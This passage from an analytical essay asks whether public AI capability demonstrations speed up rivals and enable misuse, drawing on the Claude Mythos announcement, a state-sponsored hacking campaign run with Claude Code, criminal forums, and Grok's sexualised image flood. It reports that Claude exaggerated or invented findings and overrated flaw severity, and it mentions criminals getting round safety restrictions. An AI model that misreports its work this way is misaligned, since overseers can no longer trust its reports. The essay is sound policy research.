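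Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that computing per dollar on AI chips doubles about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given level of image-recognition performance halves every nine months. Together, these would halve the cost of a given result in about six and a half months. A developer with a quarter of the leader's budget would then reach the leader's old level after about 13 months, even if it had never seen the leader's results. Language models may not follow the same rates, but over a year or more the fall in cost is large enough to make a modest effect of publicity hard to detect.

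### Were followers faster after a demonstration?

Comparing o1 with other releases on a single scale would help show whether it sped up its followers. Cloutier and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. They divide recent AI into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open models took to catch up with an early closed model from each era.

Open models took roughly 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT. They took 8.5 months to match o1, because R1 started out 12 points behind on the scale used for the comparison and only an updated version in May 2025 closed the gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also found that the original R1 hadn't fully caught up. Matching Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, took 4.8 months.

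The time followers took to catch up roughly halved from each era to the next, and o1 falls in the middle of that sequence. If surprising demonstrations were the main cause of fast following, the gaps after ChatGPT and o1 should have been the shortest. R1 followed o1 by about four months, which is also close to the usual lag on Epoch's generous definition. I see no sign in these comparisons that followers moved faster than the trend after o1.

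They can't rule it out either, because three eras make a short trend, and it may already include the effects of earlier demonstrations. If every major release speeds up rivals by a month, the average lag already reflects that speedup. Followers also had more published methods and better models to learn from each time. For image and video, there is no comparable measure of the usual lag, so it's unclear whether sixteen weeks from Sora to Kling was fast.

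| Release | New to outsiders | Kept back | Early follower | Evidence of a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Free public access in conversational form | Weights, code, data | Google's Bard, 16 weeks | Strong: press reports of staff moves, but Google already had a similar model |
| DALL-E, January 2021 | Pictures, then a paper; CLIP's weights | The complete model | DALL-E Mini, 6 months; Stable Diffusion, 19 months | Strong for DALL-E Mini, which set out to copy it |
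| Sora, February 2024 | Films and an outline of the method | Public access, details | Vidu, 10 weeks; Kling, 16 weeks | Moderate: Vidu's chief scientist described added determination |
| o1, September 2024 | Results, a scaling chart, access | Method, most of the reasoning | DeepSeek's preview, 10 weeks; R1, 4 months | Moderate: DeepSeek credited o1 but had related work under way |
| R1, January 2025 | Method and weights | Training data, code | TinyZero, a few days | Strong: it copied R1's published training method on a small scale |

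The table measures the gaps between public dates, but work on a release can start long before it becomes public. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. If a competitor had launched ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have looked like a response that took less than four months, although its training was over before ChatGPT launched.

Frequent releases also make coincidences likely. In the most recent of the three eras, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average. At that pace, a new model will follow almost any demonstration within a few weeks, even if no one is reacting to it.

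It is also easy to measure the gap to whichever later product fits the argument. In March 2024 the startup Cognition published a demonstration of Devin, an AI software engineer, which spread widely online. Volunteers began an open version, OpenDevin, within a few weeks. Yet Cloutier and colleagues credit Anthropic with the first really successful combination of a coding model and its harness, Claude Code, which became generally available in May 2025, 14 months after the Devin demonstration. The short gap shows how quickly a demonstration can lead people to attempt the same thing, while the long one probably has more to do with how long models took to become reliable.

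Better evidence would come from records of when a company approved a project, how many people worked on it and what changed in the week after a rival's announcement. Historians have some records like these for the Soviet bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI is the leaked accounts of Google's response to ChatGPT, which describe Google as already having most of what it needed to respond.

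## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability announced but not generally released

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released a constrained version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. For the nine weeks in between, anyone could read about the flaws Mythos had found in some of the world's most important software, but only organisations Anthropic had chosen could use the model. Because Mythos finds software flaws and writes exploits for them, its announcement is relevant to the misuse claim as well as the race claim. OpenAI held Sora back for longer, but Sora only makes films.

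### What Anthropic published and kept back

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

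On the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave technical details of some of the fixed flaws. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a written description of the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written it by April. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before published such an account for a model it wasn't selling.

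Anthropic withheld the model's weights, its training method and the details of unpatched flaws, which were over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found. Eleven companies and foundations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access as launch partners in Project Glasswing, an effort to fix important software before attackers had similar tools. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

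The public therefore got a demonstration, the second rung of the disclosure ladder, while the partners got model access, the fifth. Carlini and colleagues also published an outline of the harness they had used, and wrote that Mythos's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from training specifically for hacking. Rivals may have found that explanation more useful than anything else Anthropic published, but it mostly meant that they should continue what they were already doing.

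### What the imitators reproduced

The security expert Bruce Schneier describes almost exactly the mechanism behind the slogan in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, a June 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. He argues that Mythos showed the feat was possible, so open-source developers hurried to build harnesses, which don't require a data centre, to get similar results from other models. He thinks they largely succeeded. His main example is a Prague company that used a much smaller model to match the few abilities outsiders could check. He doesn't name the company, but it is probably Aisle, whose replication he had cited before.

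Several security companies tested whether other models could find the flaws that Anthropic had described. Two received the most attention. One was a flaw that Carlini and colleagues called relatively straightforward, in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. The other was the subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
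| Aisle, first test | The relevant piece of code, with explanations and hints | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 fully explained it |
| Aisle, second test | The whole file, inside a simple harness | 5 of 6 models found it in at least two of three runs | No result reported |
| Vidoc | The whole file, which the model first divided into pieces | Both models found it in every run | One model found it in every run, the other never did |
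| Semgrep | The whole file and a general instruction to find flaws | No model found it | No model found it |

Aisle's founder reported the first test within two days of the announcement (Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*). He was clear that it didn't show small models could find and exploit such a flaw by themselves. For the OpenBSD flaw, Aisle's question pointed to the kind of mistake involved. But other people often cited the test as if it had shown this ability, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a professional security tester that also describes Semgrep's experiment.

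Vidoc and Semgrep both tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were already public, and got very different results. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, a separate copy of the model examined each piece of a file. Semgrep's models had tools but only a general instruction, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep told them which function to examine. This supports Schneier's view that the harness matters a great deal. It also means that a single success or failure is not a good measure of what a model can do.

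A harness can also reduce false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Aisle reran its first test on the FreeBSD code, this time with the flaw fixed. One small open model still reported a flaw in all three runs. In Aisle's second test, where the harness reviewed each finding several times, the same model raised no false alarms in three runs but missed the real flaw once.

Even so, giving a model the right file skips much of the work, because someone looking for unknown flaws has to search the entire system. Vidoc also tested its models on three other flaws that Anthropic had described. They found one and made only partial progress on the other two.

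Aisle came closest to a full search. About a week after the announcement, it built a simple scanner that searched the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. Fort's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner produced hundreds of possible flaws, and staff used coding assistants to check the 30 or 40 that looked most promising. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one new bug. FreeBSD was still investigating another, about 26 years old, that was possibly a security flaw. All of Aisle's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the time people spent checking the results.

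Aisle then published the scanner for anyone to use, which is the clearest case of imitation here. The announcement gave Aisle a target, and within about a week the public had a cheap tool that attackers could download too. But Aisle already knew that AI could find flaws. It had been running its own, much better system since mid-2025 and had found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort later claimed in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company had matched Anthropic, with each finding three new FreeBSD flaws. Much like the Vidu team after Sora, Aisle was given a reason by the announcement to show that it could compete in work it was already doing.

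Neither Aisle nor Vidoc built a working exploit. Aisle only asked its models to explain how someone might write one. Yet Anthropic had worried most about exploits, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, Mythos took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases, compared with one or two for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Schneier's "largely succeeded" is therefore too strong for exploit writing, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict the model, although the imitators had matched much of the skill that worried Anthropic less.

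### Whether rivals were already close

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether models can complete long attacks on simulated networks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that Mythos was a step up from earlier models and completed the attack on one of these networks in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched that 3 in 10 result. On 13 May, Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, on Schneier on Security, that GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

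Only five weeks separate 7 April from 13 May, less time than Meta needed to copy GPT-3. OpenAI must therefore have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced anything, so the announcement can't explain why OpenAI was so close.

Three successes in ten attempts could come from a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the equal scores don't show that the two models were equally good. AISI had also tested an early version of Mythos in April, before it received the stronger version that Anthropic's partners were using. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

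Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that the version of Mythos given to partners was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. AISI also found that both models were well above its earlier trends, but it couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun.

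If Mythos was seven months early, a developer keeping to the trend would have reached its level around November 2026 even without encouragement from the announcement. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In July, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that lag is counted from April, they would reach Mythos's level between August and November.

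These estimates limit how much time the announcement could have saved rivals. OpenAI was too close behind to gain much, and the makers of open models could have gained a few months at most, though their usual lag already reflects any help they got from earlier demonstrations.

Progress also varied by task. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, from the security company Semgrep, tested how well models find flaws that let people reach data they shouldn't. Mythos found about 14% of the flaws. Claude Opus 5, a later public model, found 38% with almost the same accuracy, while the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash found 7%. By this measure, the public had a better model than Mythos a few months after the announcement, though finding one kind of flaw is weak evidence of an ability to write exploits.

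OpenAI reacted to Anthropic by announcing that its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was also too dangerous for general release, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. It copied Anthropic's restriction, even though race dynamics are supposed to make rivals less careful. It may have done so out of caution, or because it had seen how much attention a dangerous model attracts.

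### What defenders gained

Anthropic said that by 22 May it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI found that 21 organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May than the 2025 baseline. Some of this increase probably came from searching harder, since Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, tried Mythos, it found only one minor flaw.

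Finding flaws was also easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. The average fix took two weeks, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security firm VulnCheck in September, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public records. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but only about a tenth had reached a maintainer, and its main ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Another Anthropic page listed 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the figures.

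Garrity also found that Claude had exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 92% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51% high or critical. Other people had fixed only 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, but those fixes show that people were finding some of the same flaws without Mythos.

Most of these fixes are evidence for giving defenders access. They are much weaker evidence about the value of a public demonstration, because many partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. The company could have continued quietly, although with more than 50 organisations involved, the secret might not have lasted.

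The announcement itself alerted other organisations. Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many of them to check their software with models that were already public. Anthropic's customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of a new security product that used one of these models. That suggests the warning led to real work, but Anthropic was selling the product and gives no estimate of how much of the work would have happened anyway.

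A warning can also create demand for people who aren't available. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security companies got the best results from these models when experienced researchers guided them and checked their findings. A bank can at least move staff in response to news about Mythos, but an overworked volunteer who reads it becomes more worried and has no more time to fix anything.

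Most organisations could respond best by installing updates faster, which didn't require access to Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model built working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox flaws that Mozilla had just fixed. Once attackers have similar models, everyone else will have less time to install fixes, including those from Glasswing.

### The bank briefing and the Fable order

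The announcement reached senior officials quickly. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held an emergency meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks about the risks, according to an opinion piece in Mint. In Britain, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published joint advice on how to prepare, and The Decoder reported AISI's view that comparable models would probably follow soon. Christiano had argued that governments act on abilities they know about, and both responses are good examples. But Anthropic had also been briefing US officials privately, so the public announcement may not have been the only cause.

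The government took its strongest action only after Fable was released. Three days later, on 12 June, it used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off access for everyone. The government later lifted the order.

For the nine weeks when Mythos was mostly a demonstration, the government held meetings and prepared. It intervened when members of the public could use a version of the model, even though Anthropic had constrained that version. This is weak evidence that officials considered access more dangerous than knowledge of what Mythos could do, because access was the only one of the two that the government could still stop.

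Schneier thinks the order could gain only a little time, because other leading models were no more than a few months behind and open models were less than a year behind. He also thinks Fable's main advance was that it needed less expert guidance and no sophisticated harness. If he's right, the demonstration mostly helped experts who could build a harness themselves, while the release extended similar abilities to people who couldn't.

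### The charge that it was marketing

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". In his blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that outsiders had to trust Anthropic's figures because the company wouldn't release the details.

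Anthropic had something to gain. An *Economist* article republished by Mint (2026) noted that the company had built the model and run the tests itself. The day before the announcement, Anthropic said its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Partners would eventually pay five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor, Opus.

The same article nevertheless took the warning seriously, partly because Google had joined the project despite competing with Anthropic. Google's participation is some evidence for the warning, but joining required little of partners and gave them free use of a model that might find flaws in their products, which would be useful even if Anthropic had exaggerated. The opinion piece in Mint argues that Anthropic would have released the model broadly if the announcement were a publicity stunt, and that it gave up revenue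 by withholding it. But withholding a model can also generate publicity, as it did for OpenAI with GPT-2.

Outside tests answer the charge better. AISI found a real improvement, though Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less clear and may have consisted mostly of fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered. The sceptics' case is therefore reasonable for finding flaws but much weaker for writing exploits.

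Many participants in this argument had a stake in it. Aisle, Vidoc and Semgrep sell security products, and the security tester who criticised Aisle's first test says that Schneier appears to advise the company. On the other side, Anthropic had supported the development of ExploitBench and another test on which Mythos did best. These interests are a reason to rely more on AISI and Epoch AI, though they don't make any of the results wrong.

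The charge that the announcement was marketing also affects how we should understand the imitation. If public models could already find these flaws, the announcement was an attention hazard, meaning it drew attention to an existing capability rather than proving that a new one was possible. Exaggeration wouldn't have reduced that hazard.

### Whether attackers noticed

Over these months, the warning probably did more good than the imitation did harm. The known imitators were mostly security companies already doing similar work, and they reproduced the less dangerous half of the capability. The warning reached banks and governments that might otherwise have waited. But its net benefit was much smaller than Glasswing's totals suggest, because so much of the repair work depended on access to the model.

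That judgement could change if attackers also learned something from the announcement. There is little public evidence either way, even after Garrity's September audit, which counts flaws and fixes but has no data on what attackers were doing. Some attackers were using older Claude models before April, so hacking with AI wasn't new to them. The news that AI could find serious flaws in every major operating system might still have led them to try something more ambitious.

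The few weeks after 7 April are the most useful period for judging whether the Mythos announcement encouraged attacks, because people had heard about the model but mostly had the same tools as before. A later rise in attacks could be due to better tools, since attackers could use GPT-5.5 by mid-May and better models after that. If Anthropic and OpenAI published how many suspicious requests to find or exploit flaws they received in the weeks before and after the announcement, outsiders could see whether it had prompted more people to try.

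## Misuse: what experiments and observed cases show

To misuse an AI system, people need to know what it can do and have the skill and resources to use it. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) identifies these as the main factors in how hard misuse is. A demonstration supplies only the knowledge, while a working model reduces the skill and resources needed, because its users don't have to train it and can rely on it for some of the expertise.

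Hagendorff also ranks levels of disclosure, from a mere idea to a ready-made product, and thinks the risk of misuse grows at every step. Like Brundage and colleagues, he didn't measure this, and he accepts that an idea alone might prompt someone to act.

Hagendorff assumes that people with bad intentions will always try whatever is technically possible. If so, a demonstration could lead to misuse without creating bad intentions, by showing people who already have them what to look for. That may be all they need where tools are easy to use. He describes "deskilling", in which simple software reduces what users need to know. Once a harmful tool is free and takes one sentence to operate, some people may not be using it only because they haven't thought of it.

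### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of how much a language model can help people do laboratory work. In summer 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The others had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone got goals but no instructions.

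Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but so few people succeeded that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. They later combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks, a larger share of people with models than without had got that far.

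Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used the models came to see them as less helpful, while those who couldn't use them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Specialists and experienced forecasters also expected too much, predicting that 27% of the participants with models would finish. If would-be misusers make the same mistake, publicity may lead some of them to attempt things they can't do.

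Hong and colleagues set the goal themselves, so the trial didn't test whether publicity would inspire anyone to pursue it, but the results give a rough standard for judging publicity. The number of people who succeed is the number who try multiplied by their chance of success. The same statistical model estimates that access multiplies the chance of completing the whole core sequence by about 1.3, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If that's right, publicity that led a third more people to try would produce about as many extra successes as giving the models to everyone already trying.

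This argument supports the misuse claim, but it assumes that the newcomers are as capable as the people who would have tried anyway and that the models help only slightly. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because more specialised biology models have appeared since the trial and people are getting better at using them.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

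In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

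Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The group mostly used ordinary open-source security tools, and its own contribution was the harness that connected Claude to them. Claude also exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the operators had to check its work.

The group needed a working model to do any of this. Its members already had the skills of professional hackers, and they mainly used Claude to get a large amount of work done quickly, which no demonstration could have done for them.

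Anthropic doesn't explain what gave the hackers the idea. Claude Code had been generally available since May, and Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models on 27 August, about three weeks before it detected the campaign. The group had built its own harness, so it had probably started before the report came out, though reading about other hackers might have encouraged it.

Cases like this will always make access look decisive, because a developer can only catch people who use its service. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how people use Claude. It would not know if someone watched a demonstration of Claude and then tried the same thing with a downloaded model, or wanted to copy it but gave up because they had no suitable tool. Every case in developers' reports could therefore involve access even if publicity had inspired all of them.

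Developers could learn a little more from their own records. By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing reports that covered dozens of labelled groups. Some of these groups' early requests may mention a news story or ask Claude to reproduce something a company had demonstrated, and Anthropic could report how many did. However, people seldom tell a chatbot where they got an idea, the way al-Zawahiri told a colleague in his message about biological weapons.

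### Talk and use on criminal forums

Criminal forums are useful sources because people there discuss every company's models. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-related terms in about 373,000 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum, that deal with different parts of fraud. People mentioned AI an average of 1.4 times a month before ChatGPT's release and about 29 times a month afterwards.

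Most of these mentions of AI were in a community about hacking. The two communities about attacking banks and laundering money, which deal with the later stages of a fraud, had only eight. The first mention came 18 months after ChatGPT's release in one of them and 27 months after in the other. Both communities are small, but they would have had about 25 mentions if their members had mentioned AI as often as people in the other non-hacking communities did.

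Sundriyal and colleagues present this as evidence of where criminals are adopting AI, but their method counts someone who asks what ChatGPT is the same as someone who uses it every day. They also found that AI posts drew unusually many replies in a community where such posts were rare, but no more than other posts in the hacking community, a difference they attribute to novelty. As with Google's response to ChatGPT, it is unclear how much of the jump in mentions came from publicity and how much from access.

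In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected almost 98,000 AI-related threads posted on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 closely, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 other discussions. They found a lot of interest in AI, but adoption was patchy and mostly ineffective.

The gap was especially wide for "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safety restrictions. Newspapers and security companies gave these products a lot of attention, and forum members kept asking for free access. Yet Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used them to learn hacking or write working tools. People claiming to have made one of the best-known products complained about the press coverage and admitted that their product was "nothing more than an unrestricted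 ChatGPT".

So publicity made people want to try new tools, as the misuse claim predicts, but they mostly got little from them. The same may be true of faked voices and video in commercial fraud, which forum members discussed mainly because of news reports. AI caught on more in spam websites, social media bots and romance fraud. People in those businesses had been automating their work for years, and they make so little from each page or message that they need huge numbers.

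Discussion of a technique can also decline once people are using it successfully. Discussion of AI-written articles for spam websites peaked early and then fell steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because people had worked out how to produce them and had less to ask. Counting mentions would therefore overstate use of Dark AI and understate use of AI for spam.

Restrictions on access seem to have made misuse harder. From late 2024, forum members complained that tricks for getting round a model's safety rules were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Downloadable models don't have this problem, but members found them slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safety restrictions are a real obstacle for beginners, even when people can get round them.

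Hughes and colleagues later extended their study to July 2026. The main change was that forum members had started using Claude widely for programming in January, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. The forum members mostly used it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Better tools explain the January start more easily than publicity about AI hacking does, since Anthropic didn't announce Mythos until April.

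Forums are incomplete evidence because successful criminals may keep quiet and professional gangs often talk elsewhere. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2025 of more than 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI, with reported losses of over $893 million. That is far more activity than one would expect from eight mentions in the banking and laundering communities. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, people would be selling tools and guides for it on the forums. This argument is reasonable for small-time criminals but weaker for groups like GTG-1002, which had no reason to sell what it built.

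### Sexual deepfakes and the Grok episode

Sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people, now take almost no skill to make. They first attracted wide attention in late 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces added. These videos created the interest, but most people could not make their own until another user released FakeApp, a program that required little technical knowledge and was available by early 2018.

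Downloadable image models have made restrictions harder to enforce. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that safety restrictions work modestly well on company-hosted models, but that sophisticated users can turn to open models. According to research that Hughes and colleagues cite, communities that share child sexual abuse images retrain downloadable models, partly to get round built-in restrictions. The models gave a new means to people who already had the motive.

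Other people paid someone else to make fake nude pictures. In spring 2023, a forum member offered to make one of any woman for about a dollar. These sales suggest that some customers knew what AI could do but couldn't easily do it themselves.

That changed at the end of 2025 with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can ask Grok's account there to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X introduced a feature for editing real photographs on 29 December. Two days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January people were using the feature on a mass scale to undress women and children.

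The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post. In the nine days after it, from 31 December, the account posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

The editing feature was new, so Musk's post can't explain the whole increase. But even if Grok made all of the earlier images in the two days after the feature appeared, that would be about 156,000 a day, compared with an average of roughly 490,000 a day from 31 December. Daily output therefore at least tripled while people had the same feature.

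Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway as more users found the feature. But Grok replied in public, so users also kept seeing what other people had asked for, and each new picture demonstrated the capability again.

These totals include harmless pictures. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives two estimates of how many were sexualised. The New York Times found at least 1.8 million such images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 65% of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which suggests about 3 million over 11 days. The group didn't see the users' requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell which people had consented. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate count of about 6,700 sexually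 suggestive or undressed images an hour during one day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, close to the Times's average of at least 200,000.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people in images on 14 January. Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images in the same numbers, but the chatbot still made them in response to some requests, even when the reporters said that the people shown hadn't consented.

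Perhaps people lost interest once others could no longer see the results. But X had also made the feature harder to use, and the published counts leave out pictures made in private, so some people may have just kept making them privately.

Forum members had been selling AI undressing services for more than two years before Musk's post, so the post didn't reveal the capability. It was an attention hazard, because it drew people to a free tool that they already had on their screens. This is the clearest evidence here that publicity can greatly increase misuse, but the audience already had access to the tool. If xAI had shown the same pictures and kept the feature to itself, some people might have looked for another tool, but millions of X users couldn't have made their own images with a one-line request.

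### Copycats before AI

People also copy dramatic crimes that have nothing to do with AI. In November 1971 a man who called himself Dan Cooper hijacked an American airliner, collected $200,000 and escaped by parachute. About fifteen people tried something similar the next year, and none got away with it. The idea did not start with Cooper, though his success probably made it more attractive. Less than two weeks earlier, another man had tried the same thing on a Canadian flight, but the crew overpowered him while he was putting on his parachute. Hijackings in the United States became much rarer after airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, although Cooper's hijacking was still well known.

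The statistical evidence on suicide is better. In a 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ*, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by an average of 13% after news reports of a celebrity's suicide, while general reporting about suicide had no clear effect. This suggests that a prominent example can influence people more than information about the subject does.

Neither comparison fits AI misuse very well. Vulnerable people may identify with a celebrity who has died, whereas a criminal is looking for a useful method. Cooper's imitators could buy a plane ticket, just as X users could open Grok. These cases are more relevant to image editing than to hacking or biology, where most people who want to copy something can't.

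### An experiment that would test the misuse claim

A direct test would have to vary what people see as well as what they can use, and then let them decide for themselves whether to try anything. Researchers could do this safely with a minor form of cheating. For example, they could pay people to transcribe old letters, with a rule against using software, and randomly divide them into four groups:

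| Group | Video of software doing the job | Instructions for building the software | The software itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure | No | No | No |
| Demonstration | Yes | No | No |
| Demonstration and details | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demonstration and access | Yes | No | Yes |

The researchers would need to record both how many people tried to cheat and how many handed in acceptable work that way. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 people, 20 try without any exposure and one succeeds. After the video, 40 try and two succeed. With both the video and the software, 60 try and 45 succeed. The video would have doubled the number of attempts, as the misuse claim predicts, but access to the software would account for nearly all of the successful cheating.

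A fifth group could have the software without the video. This would test whether people who already have a tool need someone to point out the misuse. Users of X were in roughly this position before Musk's post.

The experiment would have to be large because most people wouldn't try to cheat. The researchers would need about 1,140 people in each group, or more than 4,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share who try. Hong and colleagues had 153. The software would also have to be obscure enough that people in the unexposed group hadn't already heard of it.

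Even a clear result would be about people who cheat for a few dollars, who may have little in common with spies or terrorists. Researchers can't ethically give randomly chosen people ideas for serious crimes, but they could study times when access changed and publicity didn't. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection regulator, but Italians could still read about what it did. If fraudulent messages from Italy became rarer or worse written in those weeks than messages from neighbouring countries, that would suggest that access mattered more than awareness. If nothing changed, that would be harder to interpret, since people could get round the block and few fraudsters may have been using ChatGPT so early.

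## How AI laboratories decide what to show, withhold and release

Whenever an AI company trains a better model, it has to decide what to tell people about it and who may use it, without waiting for experiments like these. Several companies have explained such decisions in writing. Their documents suggest that they have occasionally delayed a release because of the race claim, but more often because of worries about misuse and, more recently, about controlling the models.

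### GPT-2: hiding the model and publicising the result

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 with samples of its writing, test scores and a technical paper. OpenAI released the smallest of four versions and withheld the three larger ones, along with the training code and data. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others or produce spam.

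Withholding GPT-2 made sense if OpenAI was worried about misuse such as spam. But OpenAI's announcement also described the model as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with more than ten times as many parameters and more than ten times as much data. A well-equipped competitor could learn from that sentence what to try next.

OpenAI expected some researchers to reproduce the model. It hoped only to keep their number small at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model before it released its own.

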